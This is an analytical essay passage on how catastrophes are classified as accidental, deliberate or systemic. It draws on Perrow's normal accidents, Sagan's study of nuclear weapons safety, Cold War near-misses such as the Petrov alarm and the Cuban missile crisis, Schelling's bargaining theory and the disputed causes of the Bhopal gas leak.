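The other mechanism, the normal accident, can occur without rivalry. Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes its two conditions. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly changes many others. In a system with both properties, failures that would be harmless separately can combine and spread before anyone works out what is happening.

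Perrow concluded that such accidents are inevitable in these systems, and that nobody should build one if an accident would be extremely serious. He was especially doubtful about backup devices, because each one adds complexity and can encourage people to take more risks. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

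Reorganising the people who run the system may not help either. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a dilemma in which centralising control makes an organisation less complex but couples its parts more tightly, and decentralising does the reverse.

Normal accidents and arms races both pass the one-agent test, but for different reasons. In an arms race, a new leader has the same reasons to build weapons as the old one. In a complex plant, replacing the valve that stuck last time does little to prevent another accident, because the next one will probably start somewhere else.

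The two mechanisms can also work together. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) summarises Sidney Dekker's account of how organisations under sustained competitive pressure drift towards the boundary of safe operation, with each small step making the next easier to justify. The American Space Shuttle programme had similar pressure on its budget, and the Shuttle was a very complex machine. According to Dulac and colleagues, the programme had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time, each allowing the Shuttle to fly with a possible problem that engineers had not fully resolved. The Shuttle had a little over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, either alone or if a backup also failed.

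### Sagan's test

Other researchers thought Perrow too gloomy. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) recounts how Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology but avoid accidents. Their examples included nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers. In their view, an organisation can be very safe if its leaders give safety a high priority, its staff can make decisions on the spot, it learns from its mistakes, and it has plenty of backups.

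In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other by studying the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. This case seemed to be strong evidence for high-reliability theory, because the country had kept thousands of weapons for decades, some of them ready for immediate use, without an accidental nuclear war or nuclear explosion. If Perrow's theory could explain what happened even there, that would count strongly in its favour. Sagan used formerly classified archives to look for close calls and to find out what the organisations had learned from them.

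One of Perrow's cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the system wrongly, so the alarm that rang was the one ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to stop the planes on the runway. Engineers would not have listed this sequence as a way to launch nuclear-armed aircraft, and it is the sort of interaction Perrow had in mind.

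In another case, a backup for a warning system created a new way to get a false warning. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland with an early-warning radar. The bomber's crew was watching the base so that, if the radar went silent, they could report whether an attack had destroyed it. If the plane had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost the radar and its backup together, and the signals reaching them would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

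In *Limits of safety*, a conference summary of this research, Sagan names three conditions that limit safety. Extra safety devices often produce hidden common-mode failures, in which a single event disables several protections. When systems are tightly coupled, the failure of one is quickly followed by the failure of others. And the members of an organisation have their own interests, which interfere with learning from near-accidents. Sagan concluded that the history supported Perrow better than it supported the optimists.

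He makes a strong case that the weapons were less safe than their record suggested. The incidents are weaker evidence that an accidental war was inevitable, because something or somebody stopped each one before it led to war. A supporter of the high-reliability view could count the officer's action at Volk Field as a success. We also cannot estimate the probability of disaster from a list of close calls unless we know how likely each one was to go further.

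Dulac and colleagues criticise both theories. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately separated its parts, so it is not a counterexample to Perrow's theory. But they also think Perrow was too pessimistic, since he treated backups as the only engineering remedy. Designers can often remove a hazard or make a system simpler. If they can, the design is a systemic cause that somebody can change, and the accidents are not inevitable.

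### A perspective or a category

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone write in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that they found it helpful to treat structure as a perspective. They had been confused about where a structural category would end, particularly when there were incentives behind what looked like an accident or misuse. For example, misuse has a structural cause if companies publish language models to gain prestige and someone else then uses the models to spread lies.

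They say a category could still be reserved for risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as one admits that its boundaries are vague. They also describe cases that no other label fits. In one, competent people with no ill intent gradually hand over control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise stay competitive. Nothing malfunctions in the ordinary sense and nobody misuses anything, so the case doesn't fit a scheme with only accident and misuse.

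Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, goes further and treats structural risk as a distinct category with dynamics of its own. He divides it into three parts:

- Antecedent structural causes, where existing conditions make an AI system more dangerous. A race that leads a company to release a system before testing it properly is an example.
- Antecedent AI system causes, where the technology changes society, as when recommendation algorithms contribute to political polarisation.
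- Harmful feedback loops, in which the effects of these changes strengthen their own causes.

Feedback loops are the most distinctive part of systemic causes. Kilian describes one between the United States and China. American distrust of China's links between civilian and military research led to restrictions on the sale of advanced chips. The restrictions encouraged a black market and sped up China's development of its own chips, and the race and the distrust continued. Such loops are worth studying as a subject because an investigator looking for the culprit in any one incident would miss the loop, in which each government was responding to the other.

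That is a weaker claim than saying some catastrophes belong only to the structural class. Kilian concedes that sorting risks into his three parts is a chicken-and-egg problem, and that structural risk is clearer as a perspective. He also proposes simulations to study the loops, so for now the loops are mostly plausible stories about cause and effect. Biologists study heredity without claiming that every disease is either hereditary or not, and catastrophe researchers can treat structure the same way.

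### Does the class exclude anything?

One objection to calling a catastrophe systemic is that every catastrophe has systemic causes, so the label doesn't distinguish it from any other. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) comes close to accepting the premise. It argues that the global system of economic, political and social relations mediates almost all global catastrophic risk, because the harm depends on how vulnerable societies are as well as on what hits them. Its example of an exception is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space changes to a different physical state. Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* makes a similarly broad claim about AI, that the large majority of existential risk from it is structural.

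If the systemic class includes almost every catastrophe except the collapse of empty space, it is not much use for sorting. But a systemic cause can be present without accounting for much of the risk. Suppose only one virologist knows how to make a certain pathogen, she wants to release it, and nobody else is likely to follow her. Weak laboratory regulation may well be part of the causal chain, but stopping her would remove nearly all of the risk, so by the one-agent test the cause is mainly deliberate.

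Perrow's class excludes ordinary component failures, where the operators can understand what went wrong. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he also excluded disasters that involved serious managerial failures, because the technology had not made them inevitable.

If being present everywhere made the systemic class useless, the accidental and deliberate classes would be useless too, because almost every systemic catastrophe includes somebody's error and somebody's deliberate choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that competition often works through other mechanisms instead of starting a disaster by itself.

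A systemic cause does not excuse the people involved, as Arnscheidt and colleagues say explicitly about climate change. A small number of companies extract most of the fossil fuel. The global system makes this highly profitable, and the demand comes from billions of people with limited choices, but the companies are still responsible for what they do.

A more serious difficulty is that the one-agent test depends on who counts as an agent. None of the fifty skiers makes much difference to the village, so at their scale the cause is systemic. But if one company owns the mountain and could close the slope, that company controls nearly all of the risk. If it knows about the danger and keeps selling tickets, the same avalanche looks like recklessness. Similarly, Germany in 1914 can be counted as one agent among several powers, or as a chancellor and the generals pressing him to mobilise.

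A systemic cause cannot always be traced to a larger agent's decision, because sometimes there is no larger agent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that within a country, legislatures and courts can change the incentives for everyone at once. States in an arms race have no such authority above them, so they can change their incentives only by mutual agreement.

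## How would a nuclear war in the Cold War have been classified?

The United States and the Soviet Union prepared for nuclear war for four decades but never fought one, so nobody has had to decide whether such a war was an accident. But on 26 September 1983, a fault in a Soviet warning system could have started one. We can imagine the later steps easily enough to try to classify the whole war.

### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

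Shortly after midnight a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow that processed data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Within minutes it indicated four more launches, and the warning changed from "launch" to "missile strike". The duty officer was Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel with an engineering background. According to a case study by Chatham House, a policy institute in London, he was there only because a colleague was ill.

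The military had formally accepted the satellite system only nine months earlier (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Its infrared sensors were designed to detect the hot gases behind a rising missile. They viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, offer what they call a guess about the cause of the false alarm. It was close to the autumn equinox, and the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were in line. If there were high clouds over the base, they would have reflected sunlight into the sensors, with little air in the way to absorb it. As more clouds caught the light, the system would have counted more launches. The satellite viewed the base at a shallow angle as a precaution against stray sunlight,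 but that angle probably helped to cause the false alarm.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. But neither the satellite's pictures nor the ground radars confirmed a launch, although the radars could not have detected a missile until much later in its flight. Petrov also doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls that the strength of the alert made him suspicious, because it had passed 28 or 29 checks and he wasn't sure that was possible in the circumstances. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he thought the odds were only 50-50, and 23 minutes later no missile had landed.

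### What the record leaves uncertain

Most of this story comes from interviews that Petrov gave many years later. Podvig says there is virtually no documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents. The public heard about the alarm only in the 1990s, when the retired general Yury Votintsev revealed it.

The accounts disagree on important details. The BBC's article says both that Petrov decided not to report the launches and that he telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction. The political scientist Peter Katzenstein writes in *The Missiles of 1962* (2025) that Petrov did nothing, in breach of his instructions. Podvig thinks the alarm had already gone automatically to the General Staff in Moscow, in which case Petrov could not have kept it from them. Forden and his co-authors had considered this possible because Petrov seemed to remember the General Staff calling him for more information.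 Chatham House says poor weather prevented a visual check, whereas Podvig says the crew made one and saw no launch.

Petrov's motive is uncertain too. He told TIME in 2015 that he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war. But that year he also told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about that and was only trying to decide whether the computer was reliable (*Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015).

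The disagreement about who received the alarm matters most for classifying the incident. If the alarm could reach the Soviet leaders only through Petrov, a different officer could have changed the outcome, and much of the danger depended on one person. If the alarm went up the chain of command automatically and several other command centres had to assess it, replacing Petrov would have mattered much less.

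### Classifying the war that did not happen

Suppose another officer had confirmed the attack, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and his colleagues had believed the report and fired before the five missiles were due to land. Suppose the Americans had then fired back, and hundreds of millions of people had died.

This story assumes that the Soviet leaders were willing to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. The table starts with the order to fire and works back through earlier causes.

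| Where one looks | What one finds | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders' order | They fire at the United States | Deliberate | They want to destroy American targets, though only because they falsely believe that the US has attacked |
| The duty officer's report | He confirms launches that did not happen | Accidental | He makes an error while trying to give a correct warning |
| The satellite and its software | Reflected sunlight registers as missile exhaust | Accidental | The system fails, and nobody wanted it to |
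| Launch rules and flight times | Leaders must decide within minutes, on the word of their sensors | Systemic | Anyone in their position would face the same deadline |
| The tension of 1983 | Each side suspects the other of preparing to attack | Systemic | Fear makes a false alarm more believable, whoever receives it |
| The arsenals and the threat to retaliate | Governments build thousands of weapons and promise to use them if attacked | Deliberate, with a reservation | They are willing to kill millions, but hope that they won't have to |
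| The rivalry between the two states | Neither can rely on the other, or on a higher authority, for its safety | Systemic | Any government that disarmed alone would be at its rival's mercy |

The class changes four times between the top and bottom rows. It would probably change again if we went further back, because particular decisions by leaders in the 1940s helped create the rivalry, and a world war had shaped those decisions.

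Some rows of the table describe parallel causes, not steps in a single chain. The launch rules and the clouds over Montana did not affect each other, but both are causes of the order to fire. Moving down the table therefore sometimes means moving to a larger scale, from a sensor to a pair of states, rather than to an earlier cause.

The leaders had little time because missiles are fast. Forden and colleagues estimate that Soviet ground radars could give as much as 15 minutes' warning and that satellites might extend this to 30. Checking the alarm and reaching the leaders would take some of that time. A calmer General Secretary might have used the remaining minutes better, but he would have faced the same time limit.

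The tension of 1983 is a less obvious example of a systemic cause, since it grew out of particular people's choices. President Reagan was building up the American armed forces. In March he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a programme to shoot down missiles from space. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. But these choices reinforced each other. Soviet intelligence was running Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise attack. According to Chatham House, the reports were often inflated and inaccurate, which made the leaders want even more intelligence. An agent who sent a more sober report would have done little to break this loop.

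The row on arsenals includes a reservation because a cause is deliberate only if someone wanted the harm. Governments threaten retaliation to make the enemy fear the harm, so that they never have to inflict it. If a conditional willingness to kill counts as wanting the harm, this policy was a deliberate cause of the hypothetical war. Otherwise, the war was an unwanted, though perhaps foreseen, result of a policy meant to prevent war. If the rivalry left governments with little choice but to arm, the policy was mainly a systemic cause.

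### Would the alarm have led to war?

Many accounts treat the imaginary war as one that nearly happened. The BBC's article says retaliation would have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Podvig disagrees, mainly because he thinks the Soviet Union did not rely on launch on warning.

According to Podvig, a Soviet commission studied nuclear strategy in the late 1960s and chose a "deep second strike", which meant absorbing an attack and retaliating with whatever survived. The military also considered launch on warning at the time but rejected it. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet missiles in their silos, so the Soviet Union could wait out an attack and still retaliate. It also had no radars near the United States to give its leaders more time. In the early 1980s it began preparing to fire during an attack, but even then a launch order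 depended on detecting nuclear explosions.

On Podvig's account, an alarm had to pass through these stages:

1. The satellite centre informed the headquarters of the early-warning army, which informed the Air Defence Forces, which informed the General Staff. Some alarms probably went up the chain automatically.
2. The General Staff's duty officer set up a conference call, probably with the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
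3. If the leaders agreed, they sent a "preliminary command". In peacetime the weapons could not physically carry out a launch order, and this command made a launch possible.
4. The General Staff waited for confirmation of the attack, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders could then order a launch, or decide not to.

A false alarm produces no explosions, so even if everyone had believed the satellites, the process should have stopped at the fourth stage.

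Soviet officers were also used to bad warnings. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to show a senior party official how the system worked, without telling his superiors. A simulated missile attack from China set off an alarm that reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the missile forces an order to go on alert. Only one obeyed, because the others recognised the mistake.

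Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, also plays down the danger, but because he thinks the Soviet leaders would have waited for their radars to confirm the attack, as he told the Associated Press. That is a less demanding condition than waiting for explosions. He also seems to think that launch on warning was a real option, since *Stabilizing Decisions* (Dvorkin 2015) lists it among the three types of strategic nuclear strike that the Cold War produced, and urges the American and Russian presidents to abandon it. *The Hazards of Operations Involving Nuclear Weapons during the Cold War* covers false alarms on both sides and concludes that none posed a large danger of accidental nuclear war.

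The sceptics are probably right that this alarm alone was unlikely to start a war. They give several separate reasons why the process would have stopped, and their case does not depend on Petrov being unusually wise. Chatham House says the alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear war, but this is hard to reconcile with its belief that the Soviet Union planned to fire only once it was under attack.

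However, the evidence for the Soviet procedure comes largely from memoirs and interviews, and it describes what people were supposed to do. Podvig grants that the system technically allowed the leaders to launch on warning, though he thinks doing so would have been extremely risky for them. His view also seems to have changed. In 2001 he and his co-authors called the incident "all but disastrous" and said it was unclear who had the authority to launch at the time.

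If Podvig is right, the row on launch rules needs changing. Short flight times would still have put leaders under pressure, but the rules would have reduced the danger of a false alarm instead of increasing it. The original table may fit the United States better, because American early-warning officers had standards for the evidence needed to support a launch on warning.

The Americans had false alarms too. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) recounts that in November 1979 someone fed data for a simulated Soviet attack into the American warning system. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. A general telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 2.26 a.m. to say that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to correct the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from informing the president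 when he learned in a third call that no other warning system had detected any missiles.

Each of these alarms was an accident, but their recurrence was systemic. In *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, Defense Secretary Harold Brown tells President Carter that false warnings are virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" will keep them under control.

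### October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments were trying to frighten each other, whereas nobody in Washington was trying to frighten the Soviet Union on the night of Petrov's alarm twenty-one years later. Tracing the causes of a nuclear war back would therefore lead to different findings in the two cases.

The Soviet Union had secretly begun to install nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine", and threatened full retaliation if a missile from Cuba struck any country in the Americas. The crisis ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Two of the most dangerous incidents happened the day before the settlement.

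In one incident, Captain Charles Maultsby was flying an American U-2 spy plane near the North Pole to collect radioactive particles from a Soviet nuclear test. The northern lights made it hard to see the stars he was navigating by, and he strayed into Soviet airspace. An unidentified voice on his radio told him to make a turn that would have taken him further in. He worked out where he was when he picked up Russian music, and turned for Alaska. Soviet fighters had taken off to chase him. Lewis and colleagues say the fighters gave up because they needed fuel, whereas Katzenstein says they held their fire at the last moment.

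The US Air Force sent two fighters to find Maultsby and escort him home. Because of the crisis, ground crews had replaced the fighters' ordinary missiles with nuclear ones. In theory only the president could authorise their use, but each pilot was alone in his cockpit and could have fired by pressing a few buttons. Khrushchev later wrote to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

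The other incident involved B-59, a Soviet submarine near Cuba carrying at least one nuclear torpedo. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. The United States had warned the Soviet Union about this, but nobody had told the submarine commanders. According to Lewis and colleagues, B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might already have begun and announced that he was going to "blast them now". A fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, perhaps with help from the political officer, persuaded him to wait for orders from Moscow.

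Katzenstein gives a different account, in which the submarine had already surfaced when American planes dropped flares and fired tracer bullets around it. One of the commanders thought the submarine was under attack and ordered the crew to dive and ready the torpedo. Arkhipov stayed on the bridge a little longer and saw an American ship signalling an apology.

If either incident had led to war, an investigator who looked near the end of the chain would have found mishaps, such as a navigation error or a message that nobody passed on. But both incidents were dangerous partly because of what leaders had chosen to do. Maultsby's flight was a routine mission, but the planes sent to find him carried nuclear missiles because of the crisis. The depth charges were part of the blockade, which was a deliberate attempt to put pressure on Khrushchev. The causes immediately behind the accident are systemic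 in the 1983 table but deliberate in 1962, when each side was knowingly making the situation more dangerous to get its way.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling had already explained why a leader might do this when he described "the threat that leaves something to chance". A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a leader can credibly do something that might start a war, as long as the outcome is partly outside his control.

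Suppose two leaders, A and B, disagree about something worth 50 points to A and 20 to B, and each would lose 1,000 points in a nuclear war. A can't credibly threaten to start a war if B refuses to give way, because A would lose 1,000 points over something worth 50. But A might take a step with a 1 per cent chance of causing war, such as stopping B's ships at sea. If B gives way whenever war does not break out, A's expected gain is 0.99 × 50 minus 0.01 × 1,000, or 39.5 points.

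On the same assumption, the gamble is worthwhile for A as long as the chance of war is below about 4.8 per cent, whereas B can tolerate only about 2 per cent. If both know these figures, B should give way immediately. In a real crisis neither side knows how much risk the other will tolerate, so each may raise the danger to find out, using the chance of an accident to bargain.

For this to work, the danger must be real. Katzenstein quotes Schelling as saying that the uncertainty must "come from somewhere outside of the threatener's control". A leader who could stop the crisis safely at any moment would only be bluffing. Events like those on Savitsky's submarine made Kennedy's pressure dangerous, although Kennedy did not know what was happening on board.

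A war that began this way would be hard to place in any of the three classes. The leaders wanted the risk of war as a means, but they did not want the war, so under the definitions used here their bargaining would not be a deliberate cause of it, even though they created the danger on purpose. "Recklessness" is closer, if the risk was unjustified. But a reckless driver usually ignores a danger he would happily do without, whereas Schelling's leader needs the danger because the threat depends on it.

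Katzenstein writes that, in Schelling's theory, decisions cause nuclear war and accidents do not. Shortly after the crisis, the film director Stanley Kubrick asked Schelling how a nuclear war might plausibly begin, and Schelling could not think of a way. Katzenstein's account seems to conflict with Schelling's use of accidents as a threat, but decisions and accidents can both be part of the same explanation, since a leader decides to create the conditions in which an accident could lead to war.

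A stronger objection is that Schelling expected the two sides to become more careful as they approached the brink. Kennedy and Khrushchev may have done so. Katzenstein argues that both came to fear an unintended war more than they feared each other, and Kennedy delayed when he could. So the crisis looks less like a deliberate contest of risk in its last days than in its first. But Savitsky took no part in the bargaining and could not receive messages from Moscow, and the pressure that was supposed to make his leaders cautious made him want to fire.

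The leaders also did not know how much risk they were taking. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned at a conference in Havana in 1992 that there had been about 40,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, not 10,000. The troops already had short-range nuclear weapons, which the local commander had controlled for several days. In the example above, A might think he was taking a 1 per cent risk when the true risk was far higher.

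### The nuclear literature's own classes

People who study nuclear weapons have their own names for the ways in which a war could start. They do not all use them in the same way, but these are common definitions:

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Equipment fails, or someone mishandles it, and a weapon goes off without anyone deciding to use it | A bomb explodes after the plane carrying it breaks up |
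| Unauthorised | Someone with physical control of a weapon uses it without permission | One of the pilots looking for Maultsby fires a nuclear missile on his own initiative |
| Inadvertent | People with authority use nuclear weapons because of a false alarm or misunderstanding, or because a conflict escalates in a way that neither side wanted | Soviet leaders fire in response to the alarm of 1983 |
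| Deliberate | People with authority decide to start a nuclear war, without such a mistake or loss of control | One state launches a planned surprise attack |

The first example, an accidental detonation, nearly happened in January 1961, when an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One began its detonation sequence. Three safety mechanisms failed, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Podvig treats such accidents separately from false alarms because a single explosion would usually be unlikely to lead to war.

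"Accidental nuclear war" is often used loosely for any nuclear war that isn't deliberate, and some writers use it for wars that begin with a false alarm. "Inadvertent" can also have a narrower meaning. Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) is about conventional military operations that endanger an enemy's nuclear forces and so provoke an unplanned nuclear response. The hunt for B-59 is a good example.

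These classes all concern the moment when someone uses the weapon, so none of them is systemic. They depend on whether anyone decided to use it, whether that person had permission, and whether the decision rested on a mistake. They are more stable than the accidental, deliberate and systemic classes because the investigator always looks at roughly the same causal level. The hypothetical war of 1983, for example, remains inadvertent whether or not rivalry forced the two countries to build their arsenals.

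Even so, it can be hard to tell which class applies. Lewis and colleagues, relying on one of the captains, report that commanders of the submarines near Cuba could use their nuclear torpedoes if depth charges ruptured the hull, if they came under fire on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. On B-59, three senior officers had to agree. Suppose they had agreed and fired. The class would depend on where the submarine was when they argued, and the accounts disagree about that. In Katzenstein's version, it was on the surface and seemed to be under fire, so the officers would arguably have been following their orders and the attack would have been inadvertent. In Lewis and colleagues' version, it was still underwater and they mention no rupture of the hull, so the attack would have been unauthorised.

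Lewis and colleagues also list thirteen cases in which states came close to using nuclear weapons, with a cause for each. The cause given is "faulty computer chip" for the false warning of June 1980, "technical error" for the alarm of 1983, and "conflict escalation" for the fighting between India and Pakistan in 1999. These labels come from different causal levels, since a chip is a component and an escalating conflict involves two states. Using the list to compare the dangers of machines and politics would therefore partly measure which causal level Lewis and colleagues chose for each case.

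### Waltz's images and Allison's models

Two well-known schemes from political science avoid this problem by making the level explicit. Kenneth Waltz, in *Man, the State, and War* (1959), sorted explanations of war into three "images", according to whether the proposed main causes lie in human beings, the internal organisation of states, or the system of states.

All three images can explain the imaginary war of 1983. An explanation based on human beings would include Andropov's fear of a surprise attack or a duty officer's panic. One based on the organisation of states might include the reasons the Soviet military rushed an unreliable system into service and then kept its faults secret. One based on the system of states would start from the fact that no world government could protect either side from the other, so both had to watch for an attack.

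Waltz thought these three answers were compatible. In his view, people and states supply the immediate causes of war, while the lack of any authority above states is a permissive cause, which allows wars to happen without determining when. The systemic class therefore fits almost any war between states but does little to explain why a war would start on one night and not another.

His images distinguish causes by their scale, not by how close they are to the event, since fear, secrecy and the lack of a world government would all have been present when the siren sounded.

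Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) examines the Cuban missile crisis itself, using three models of how governments act:

- **Rational actor.** A government behaves like one person who chooses the best way to reach a goal. Kennedy blockaded Cuba because it put pressure on Khrushchev with less risk than an air strike.
- **Organisational process.** What a government does is largely the output of organisations that follow their routines. An air-sampling flight goes ahead in the middle of a crisis, and nobody passes a warning about depth charges to the submarines.
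- **Governmental politics.** A decision results from bargaining among officials with different interests and amounts of power. It may be one that none of them would have chosen alone.

The choice of model affects how a war is classified. If B-59 had fired, a writer who used the rational actor model would probably look for the purposes behind the blockade and the missiles, and find a deliberate contest. One who used the organisational model would focus on the message that nobody passed on. That failure could be an accidental cause if it was a single lapse, or a systemic one if the navy's routines made such lapses likely whoever was on duty. The bargaining model also suggests a systemic cause, because the policy might have been nobody's first choice.

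The models are not equally good for every question. The rational actor model explains reasonably well why Kennedy preferred a blockade to an immediate attack, but it does little to explain why Maultsby was over Siberia. Katzenstein points out that it has trouble explaining even the leaders' behavior. Kennedy's advisers still disagreed after ten days of constant discussion, and he made some of his arrangements with Khrushchev without their knowledge.

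Katzenstein's chapter is a recent example of deliberately changing the causal level. He begins with the leaders' calculations and emotions, then turns to organisational failures, using Sagan's findings about American nuclear forces. He thinks both approaches separate people too neatly from machines, and leaders from the organisations around them. So he adds a third approach, from science and technology studies, which treats a nuclear force as a network of thousands of people, weapons, radars and procedures. On this view, the president's power to launch is real but depends on the rest of the network working.

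He draws here on Jairus Grove, a scholar of international relations who sees no clear starting point for a decision to launch. Where an investigator begins, and at what scale, depends on the question. The 1983 table fits this description well, because nothing in the events themselves marks one row as the real cause.

But once we choose a question, the evidence can still support some answers better than others. If we ask why Savitsky might have mistaken practice depth charges for an attack, the fact that Moscow knew about the charges and had not told him is a much better answer than the lack of a world government.

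## Have disasters that happened been given all three labels?

People have described both the gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984 and the "flash crash" of the US stock market in 2010 as an accident, a deliberate act and the product of a system. We could decide what happened in the imaginary war of 1983, but after real disasters like these, people disagree about what happened as well as about what to call it.

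Some of these people chose different causal levels, but others disagreed about the facts. If one witness says that a man tripped and another says that somebody pushed him, they are looking at the same level, and at least one of them has missed something. That kind of disagreement is not evidence that the class of a disaster depends on the level.

### The leak at Bhopal

Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, used methyl isocyanate (MIC) to make insecticide at a plant in Bhopal. MIC is a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, an underground tank called E610 held about 41 tonnes of it.

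*Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024), an issue of the chemical engineering journal Loss Prevention Bulletin, describes what followed. About a tonne of water got into the tank and started a reaction. Iron, probably from rusty pipes, sped up the reaction, and the pressure rose until it opened a relief valve. Over about two hours, 28 to 30 tonnes of toxic chemicals escaped and spread over the city while its residents slept.

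Nobody knows exactly how many people died. The Indian government told its Supreme Court in 2006 that the gas had killed 15,248 people and injured 554,895, while the Bulletin's editorial gives only a figure of over 10,000 deaths. Estimates from the 1980s are lower. NCJRS (1988), a US government library on criminal justice, gives a range of 2,500 to 10,000 in its summary of a book about the disaster. The later figures are probably higher partly because people kept dying from the after-effects.

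### How the water got in

The two main inquiries were by Union Carbide and its consultants and by the Council of Scientific and Industrial Research, an Indian government body. Both concluded that water had reacted with the MIC in E610, but they disagreed about how the water got there.

The Indian inquiry blamed a cleaning job in which workers washed out a filter more than 100 metres from the tank without first inserting a slip blind, a metal plate that blocks a pipe (Macleod, 2014, *Impressions of Bhopal*). It concluded that the water backed up into a shared vent line and ran along it to the tank.

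This would have been difficult, because closed valves were in the way. The line was also dry when investigators drilled into its lowest point two months later. Arthur D. Little, the consultancy that Union Carbide hired, calculated that with three drains open the hose could raise the water only 21 centimetres of the 3.1 metres it had to climb. But History Today's *Clearing the Fog* points out that only two drains were flowing some of the time, so the water might have risen further. Macleod adds that nobody knows which valves the workers had opened, and that the violent reaction could have cleared the line afterwards.

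Union Carbide's position became more definite over time. In March 1985 its investigators said that 120 to 240 gallons of water (roughly 450 to 900 litres) could have entered the tank "inadvertently or deliberately", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*. The company's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "I can't impute malice here at all" (Los Angeles Times, *Firm Calls 'Deliberate' Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*). Kalelkar (1988), in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, presented Arthur D. Little's conclusion that somebody had almost certainly connected a hose directly to the tank. Union Carbide later said that only sabotage could have caused the leak.

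The supposed saboteur was a disgruntled employee. The evidence was a missing pressure gauge, a hose that somebody had left running, and log sheets that somebody seemed to have altered. Macleod calls it circumstantial and says that everyone on shift that night disputes the theory.

The Bulletin summarises a 2016 explanation by Kenneth Bloch, a reliability engineer, that fits much of the same evidence. The operators had been trying for days to push the MIC out of E610 with nitrogen, but the tank would not hold pressure, probably because solid deposits were keeping a vent valve from closing. Bloch thinks they connected a hose just above the tank to wash the vent valve, and relied on a single closed valve, which also leaked, to keep the water out of the tank.

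Workers at the plant sometimes removed a gauge to make room for a hose, so a missing gauge and a running hose could both be signs of a bad repair. Workers who had made that mistake would also have had a reason to alter the logs. Bloch's theory seems more likely than sabotage because it explains the clues without assuming that anyone wanted to do harm. But it is a reconstruction made three decades later, and the Bulletin accepts that we may never know how the water got in.

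Most of the people who argued about the cause of the Bhopal disaster had something to gain. A finding of sabotage could have reduced the parent company's liability, as some legal experts said at the time in *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*. It could also have helped the plant's former production manager, whose lawyer later argued in a Bhopal court that there had been sabotage, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The workers on shift had reason to deny both sabotage and a botched repair.

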